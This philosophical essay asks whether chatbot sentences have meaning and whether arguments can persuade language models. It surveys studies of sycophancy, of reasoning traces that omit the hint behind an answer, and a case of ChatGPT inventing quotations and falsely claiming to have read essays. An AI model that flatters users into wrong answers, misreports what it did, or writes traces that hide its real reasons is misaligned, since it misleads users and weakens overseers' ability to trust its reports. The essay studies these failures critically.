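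A strict follower of Grice will therefore deny that Claude's sentence means anything, and say that the reader supplies the meaning. The reader can still learn from it that Madrid is the capital, as he might learn the temperature from a thermometer. Grice recognised a sense of "mean" that needs no speaker, as in "those spots mean measles". But spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas a chatbot's sentence can apparently be false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced the claim that it was reading "every word", along with quotations she had never written. As Stone and Stojnić point out, we can call that claim false only if it meant something.

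Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the third claim instead. They hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France. Understanding and answering a question normally go with having beliefs and goals, so they attribute those too. They also argue that a system's failures are poor evidence that it has no mind. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans can't have minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. On this view, Claude means that Madrid is the capital of Spain and is telling the user so.

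This is a good reply to people who judge machines by human standards, but it relies heavily on the first observation, and observations of this kind have misled people before. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own words into questions, felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Stone and Stojnić also complain that the book doesn't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, given what we know about how it works.

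### Meaning without anyone who means it

Stone and Stojnić deny the second claim. They argue that a sentence gets its meaning from the public conventions of the language, and that this already holds for human speech. Suppose a doctor means to remind his child about a school test but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. Or suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. Her answer is false and she loses the point, though she would have said something true if her intention fixed the meaning.

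Stone and Stojnić also need to explain what makes Claude's output a word, since waves could leave marks shaped like "Spain" on a beach without producing a word. They say a speaker produces a particular word if she selects it from a mental store and its history leads back through other speakers to whoever coined it. Language models seem to do something similar. During training, a model comes to represent "racket" in one way when it appears near "tennis" and in another when it appears near "din", and these representations affect what the model writes. The model learned them from text by people who were using the two words spelled "racket". Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even if it does not intend to follow the rules.

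Pronouns are a harder case, because what "she" refers to seems to depend on whom the speaker has in mind. Stone and Stojnić answer with the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People reportedly hear this as a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though the speaker could easily have meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention determined whom the pronoun refers to, nobody should hear a mistake. Stone and Stojnić conclude that grammatical rules connect the pronoun with Reagan. The example may not convince every reader, and their account of context depends on many more like it.

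On their view, when Claude produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, even if Claude has no mind, intentions or rationality. They set aside the separate question of whether Claude itself means it.

| View | Does the sentence mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain? | Does Claude mean it? | What we may call communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of Grice | No, though a reader may take it that way | No | Only exchanges in which the speaker has communicative intentions. The user is reading an instrument. |
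| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes, Claude is asserting it | The exchange with Claude, as with a person. With alien contents, bridging may give something close to communication. |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes, by the conventions of English | Left open | The user receives a true sentence. Communication would require further capacities that the sentence doesn't prove Claude has. |

Stone and Stojnić seem to be right about slips of the tongue, but a follower of Grice can accept this and still hold that intentions matter to meaning. The contestant's word "rats" means rats because generations of speakers have used it, usually intentionally, to talk about rats. If no one had ever intended to communicate anything, there might be no conventions for her slip to fall under. Stone and Stojnić claim only that Claude acts in accordance with these conventions, not that it takes part in them as people do. Intentions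 may therefore still matter to the meaning of Claude's sentence, even if they belong to the people whose language it learned.

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that talking with a chatbot is real conversation, not a simulation. It does not assume that the chatbot is conscious, or that its sentences are meaningful in the same way as a person's justified assertions. Its position is compatible with Stone and Stojnić's account, but a follower of Grice would probably say that only one party is conversing.

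Stone and Stojnić's account also answers the worry about "snow is white". If GPT-3's words have the right history, they have their ordinary meanings, however strange the model's internal workings are. But the account helps little with the map-making system, whose symbols have no history among human speakers.

A system could also move gradually from the first case to the second. Suppose two chatbots manage a warehouse together and at first exchange messages in English. One of them replaces "the pallet that keeps falling over" with an invented string of letters, and the other adopts it. Stone and Stojnić allow that a new word can get its meaning from the circumstances in which it was introduced, whatever anyone intended, so a supervisor could find out what the string means by looking at the pallet. If the chatbots then replace the rest of the vocabulary and the grammar, she can no longer use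 English conventions to interpret the messages. She will have to watch what changes in the warehouse when a message changes, and she may find that some messages match nothing she has a word for.

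## Can an argument change a language model's mind?

Most chatbot users can argue in English, so they don't need to decode invented words. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether she can take the 8:15 train and catch the ten o'clock ferry. It says yes, because the train arrives at 9:40. She points out that the ferry company stops boarding half an hour before departure, so she would have to reach the port by 9:30. The chatbot replies that she is right and will miss the ferry.

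If a friend had given these replies, we would say that Nadia had persuaded him. We would mean that the same person heard her argument and then agreed with it, that he had thought she would catch the ferry, and that he changed his mind because of the boarding rule rather than agreeing just to end the conversation. It is not obvious that any of these things is true of the chatbot.

### Where the concession is kept

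Since a network's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, Nadia's argument has changed only the text of the conversation. The network uses that text to generate each reply, so if she asks for another route, its answer will probably take the boarding rule into account. If she starts a new conversation, that text won't be included, and the network's answer will probably again be that she can catch the ferry.

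Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note might record that Nadia must reach the port by 9:30, but not why. People also remember conclusions after forgetting the arguments for them. But Nadia could have typed the note herself and got the same result, without giving the chatbot a reason.

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, Nadia has persuaded. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies each quasi-agent with a conversation and its memory, not with the network or the hardware. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the network partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. For example, while the network generates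 a reply agreeing with Nadia, it may also be generating one that tells another passenger he will catch the ferry.

Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he points out that a company may process one reply in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Only the written record connects the replies, much as a new doctor may have only her predecessor's notes on a patient. If Birch is right, there was no single thing that first thought Nadia would catch the ferry and later stopped thinking so.

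Beckmann and Butlin reply that the text is not the only connection between the steps. As a network processes each word, it stores intermediate results and uses them to process later words. For example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and before it began the line, a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had already appeared. Stored results carried this pattern forward while Claude wrote the words in between. If a company moves the conversation to another machine running the same network, that machine usually rebuilds the stored results from the text, and they are almost identical to the originals.

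Beckmann and Butlin think that a conversation acquires a new mind when the company switches models, because a different network would compute different results. Chalmers thinks that the same partner continues. If the switch happens just after Nadia's argument, the new model continues from a record in which the chatbot has already conceded. On Chalmers's view, she is still talking to whatever she persuaded, while on Beckmann and Butlin's view, it is gone and its successor never held the opinion she argued against.

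### Changing a view or changing the character

A language model can also play many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the most familiar. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a long conversation gradually led a model to talk about its own experience, until it claimed to be conscious. Researchers tracked this change in the network's internal activity along a line from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and nomad. When they kept the activity near the assistant's end of the line, the model stopped claiming to be conscious.

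If each stable character is a separate mind, a conversation that seems to persuade the assistant that it is conscious actually replaces it with another character, which believed in its own consciousness from the start, and the assistant's view never changes. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously, though they also see a good reason to count only one mind. The new character can access everything the network stored while playing the assistant, much as Phineas Gage kept his memories after an iron rod went through his brain and changed his personality.

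They also edited the stored results directly. After a conversation of this kind, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. When they shifted the results stored at its own earlier words towards the assistant, it called itself a language model all ten times. This was not persuasion, because nobody had given the model a reason to change its answer, but a user who saw only the replies could not have known that. The experiment was small and used a single model.

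Keeling and Street locate a chatbot's character in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of model. They compare it with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and another player's bard talks the queen into sparing him. Roberta's decision explains what happened, so we don't need to say that the queen has a mind. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character can't be explained away like this, because nobody can predict the conversation efficiently without attributing beliefs to the character. They add that on a view like Dennett's this is enough for it to have beliefs, but they do not claim to have shown that such a view is right.

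Users seem to manage without an answer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that people feel they can recognise Claude by its behaviour, although few could distinguish a network from one of its runs. But this recognition doesn't help Nadia, because tomorrow's conversation may sound exactly like Claude and contain nothing about the boarding rule.

| What Nadia might have persuaded | What her argument changed | Difficulty |
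|---|---|---|
| The network | Nothing, since its weights stay the same | It may be telling other passengers the opposite |
| One model's part in the conversation | The stored results behind its later replies | It ends if the company switches models |
| The whole conversation | The text that later replies build on | Different models may produce different parts of it |
| The character | The beliefs that best predict its replies | A long conversation may replace it with another character |

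The conversation seems the best candidate for what was persuaded, whether or not it survives a switch of models. It contains the original answer, the argument and the different answers that followed, and persuasion requires no more continuity than that. But because the change is confined to one conversation, persuading a chatbot is much less useful than persuading a friend, who can warn other people about the boarding rule next week.

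### Was there a view to change?

Nadia's friend might never have thought about the ferry before she asked. If his first answer was a guess, her argument gave him an opinion rather than changing one he already held. A chatbot's first answer could also be a guess, since the system picks each word partly at random. To find out, Nadia could ask the same question in 20 new conversations. If 19 of the answers say she will catch the ferry, the answer is at least stable. If only 11 do, a different answer after her argument is weak evidence that the argument had any effect.

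A stable answer may still fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standards for belief. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating a model's stated probabilities as behavioural commitments, whatever produces them. Grzankowski and colleagues go further and argue for attributing beliefs to models, citing Stevan Harnad's point that we would credit a lifelong pen pal with a mind without ever having seen him. The comparison is reasonable, but most chatbot conversations are short, and a user usually sees only one answer before starting to argue.

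Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that seeing its own earlier answer can make a language model more likely to keep it. They asked models a question, gave them advice and asked again. The models changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer than when the researchers had hidden it. People also tend to defend what they have already said, but they remember their answers, whereas the researchers could remove this effect in the models by deleting the first answer from the text.

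### Reasons and pressure

When Nadia mentioned the boarding rule, she also let the chatbot know that she disagreed. It might have conceded if she had said only "I don't think that's right". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with users at the expense of accuracy. In a 2023 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that several AI assistants often gave up correct answers when users challenged them. Stone and Stojnić blame the human raters whose preferences guide training, who often prefer a convincing reply that supports a user's mistake.

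Later models had the same problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong answer 64 per cent of the time on average. This shows that an opinion given without reasons can sway a model, but not whether a good reason would have more effect.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They asked four small models questions about common misconceptions, obscure people and works, factual claims and arithmetic. When a model answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with relevant evidence, such as a passage from Wikipedia. In a further test, the user presented the note's contents as her own view.

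| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after reading the note | Corrected it when the user presented the note as her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models changed their answers more often under pressure than in response to evidence, but the questions differed. The models faced pressure on questions they had answered correctly and received evidence on questions they had got wrong, which were probably harder for them. The last two columns are easier to compare because the evidence and questions were the same. All four models corrected fewer answers when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion. This was a mistake if they were judging only the evidence, though a reader might reasonably trust a reference work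 more than a stranger's opinion.

The arithmetic questions came closest to testing an argument, because the note was a worked solution. The models corrected between 67 and 90 per cent of their wrong answers after reading it. They may have followed the steps or copied the result at the end. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give other models a solution with the same result and a mistake in the middle.

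Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi (2025) found that a detailed rebuttal from a user was more likely to persuade a model than one without detail, even when its conclusion was wrong. Models were less likely to side with the user's answer when they judged both answers at once than when the user gave the same reasoning as an objection in conversation. *SWAY* (2026) reports a finding by Fanous and colleagues that rebuttals with citations were the most effective at producing sycophancy. A model that can't check a citation may treat it as a reason.

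### Flattery or too much trust?

A model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be sycophantic, or it may be treating what she says as evidence. If someone who lives near the port says the ferry closes early, that is a reason to believe it. Atwell and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling a model that a third person held an opinion, and then that the user held the same opinion. Any additional shift in the model's answer in the second case was due to the opinion being the user's.

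Whether an opinion came from the user or a third person made very little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. If the third person's opinion had left it at 50 per cent, the user's would have left it at about 52. The smallest Llama model would have gone from 50 to about 76, although the third person's opinion had hardly moved it. For GPT-4o mini, most of the shift occurred when anyone held the opinion, even if that person wasn't the user.

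Atwell and colleagues also asked the models how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, then used Bayes's rule to calculate how much the models' estimates should have changed. Some models changed their estimates too little when given only the evidence, and adding the user's opinion brought them closer to the correct figure. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, and it illustrates why a correct change of answer is not enough to count as persuasion.

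Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four more capable models. They took questions that a model could answer, added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, and attributed the sentence to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The sentence influenced the models somewhat more when it was attributed to the user than to a friend, and much more when it was attributed to an expert or reference work. Its influence also grew when the source had a better record of being right. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's answer.

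If the models were flattering the user, they should have been less compliant when she couldn't see the answer. So Shapira and colleagues told them in some cases that only a private examiner would read it. This made little difference, although a separate task showed that the models could identify who would see the answer and use that information. The result counts against deliberate flattery, but it doesn't rule out a habit that the models acquired when developers rewarded them for pleasing people, since a habit may continue even when the user can't see the answer.

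Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a reliable source. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have improved the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of the user's suggestions and 98 per cent of the source's. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21 per cent of the user's and 27 per cent of the source's. Opus 5 was therefore less sycophantic largely because it was less likely to adopt suggestions from either. An agent that responded well to reasons would have rarely adopted the user's unsupported suggestions but usually adopted the source's when they were correct.

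The two tendencies also seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. When they set these weights to zero, the models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on tests of reading, knowledge and programming, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained models to resist pressure. On factual claims, the trained Llama 3.1 gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when given evidence. The conflict isn't inevitable, since the same kind of training on questions about obscure people and works reduced yielding and increased correction.

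These experiments mostly test whether a model trusts a source or uses a piece of information, and provide less evidence about whether it can follow a long argument. They also suggest a way for Nadia to test whether her argument worked. She could restart the conversation and object without giving a reason, then restart it again and give a bad reason, such as that the ferry is blue. If the chatbot concedes only when she mentions the boarding rule, she has good evidence that the rule changed its answer.

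She should also check what else changed. When Amanda Guinzburg caught ChatGPT inventing quotations from her essays, it wrote that she was "absolutely right to be frustrated" and that it had not read one of the essays, which she could prove. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, its reply still falsely implied that it had read others.

### What the reasoning trace leaves out

Reading the chatbot's reasoning trace may not show Nadia why it changed its mind. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern.

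Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the option in the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The traces that left it out were, on average, longer than the ones that mentioned it.

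Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found something similar without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and separately asked the question with the two reversed. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on about 13 per cent of pairs, but the best reasoning models did it on fewer than 1 per cent.

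A chatbot's trace could therefore discuss the boarding rule at length even though Nadia's tone decided its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, accounts for this by grading the trace and the answer separately. It counts an answer as sycophantic if the answer moves towards the user's mistake, even if the reasoning looks sound.

Chen and colleagues' result is limited because a model can follow a professor's hint without working anything out, so it may have no need to write the hint down. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that were useful only after some calculation. The models' traces then nearly always showed that they were using the hints. So a trace seems to be a better guide when a model has to write to reach its answer. Nadia's argument needed only one subtraction, which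 a capable model could do without writing anything.

In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the text a model writes before an answer may improve the answer without meaning what it appears to mean. In experiments by the same group, small networks learned to solve mazes from examples that included the steps of a search. The networks often found the right path after writing steps that made no sense. Networks trained on steps from the wrong mazes did about as well as the others.

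This is strong evidence that steps can be useful without being valid, at least for small networks that learn only about mazes. It is weaker evidence about models that have learned English, where the ordinary meaning of a sentence affects what the model writes next. Millière and Rathkopf cite studies of language models' internals, which found that the models extract information from their earlier steps to assemble an answer. They also mention a proof that a network of the usual kind can't solve some problems in a single pass and needs intermediate steps. These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, since a trace can help produce an answer and still omit the factor that decided it.

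### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When shoppers were asked why they had chosen a pair, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have made a difference.

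Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their judgments. When asked, they give an explanation that seems plausible in their culture, which is why onlookers tend to give the same one. Anthropic researchers found a close parallel in 2025 when they looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

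The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers explained themselves afterwards, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people describe their thinking more accurately if they speak while still working on a problem. By that standard, a trace should be more reliable than the shoppers' explanations. But a shopper who thought aloud while choosing would probably still have talked about the knit and the colour, without mentioning which pair was on the right.

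We still think reasons can persuade people, even though people in the stocking study misreported theirs. So we should not require a model to report its reasons accurately before we say that an argument moved it. Nadia's friend, for example, might accept the boarding rule and later insist that he had known about it all along. For both him and the model, whether the answer would have changed without the argument is better evidence than what they report.

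In a 2011 paper and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves, persuade others and judge other people's arguments. This could explain why people account for their own behavior so fluently and sometimes so inaccurately. On this view, we would expect people to look for reasons that support their own side, and listeners with different interests to look for the flaws.

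In a 2016 study by Mercier and three colleagues, participants solved some problems and gave their reasons. The researchers later showed them one of their own answers and arguments as if it came from someone else. Many didn't notice, and more than half of those people rejected the argument. Ma and colleagues' models also treated the same material differently when its source changed, so this alone doesn't distinguish the models from people.

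Not all psychologists accept Mercier and Sperber's theory, but if it is right, a reasoning trace that defends an answer without revealing what caused it resembles human reasoning more than its critics suggest. Models learn from writing in which people mostly justify themselves to readers, so we might expect them to produce justifications. But people also had to avoid being fooled, because someone who believed every confident stranger would have lost food, money and friends. A chatbot loses nothing when a user misleads it, and its developers may have rewarded it for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a lapse in the vigilance that Sperber and others attribute to human listeners.

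### What can these models show about minds in general?

Language models show that traits which go together in people can occur separately. A chatbot without stored notes can follow an objection in English and admit defeat, but it won't remember the next day that it lost. It is a counterexample to what someone might once have assumed, that anything able to argue this way would also remember the result. This holds even if the chatbot has no mind, because the assumption was only about what such a system could do.

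It is harder to learn from a model's successes. A chatbot may accept a good argument because it was trained on millions of exchanges in which people accepted good arguments. Its agreement is poor evidence of how a machine that learned in some other way would respond. Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a guide to other minds. Researchers who do this will tend to find those abilities in models trained on human writing, which tells us little about how common the abilities are among other possible minds.

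Human writing also doesn't determine how persuadable a model will be. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 came from the same company and presumably learned from much of the same text, yet one was several times as likely as the other to change its answer. Ma and colleagues moved their models' scores by tens of percentage points with further training. Developers therefore can't rely on the many arguments in a model's training text to make it responsive to reasons.

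The most informative test would use a system that had never seen people argue. But the system would need to learn a language before anyone could argue with it, and it would normally learn one from human writing. Researchers could instead remove every case of someone giving way to an argument from a model's training text, then test whether the model still changed its answers more often for good reasons than for bad ones. This would be expensive, and finding every case would be difficult because even a mathematics textbook often begins with a natural mistake and explains why the reader should give it up.
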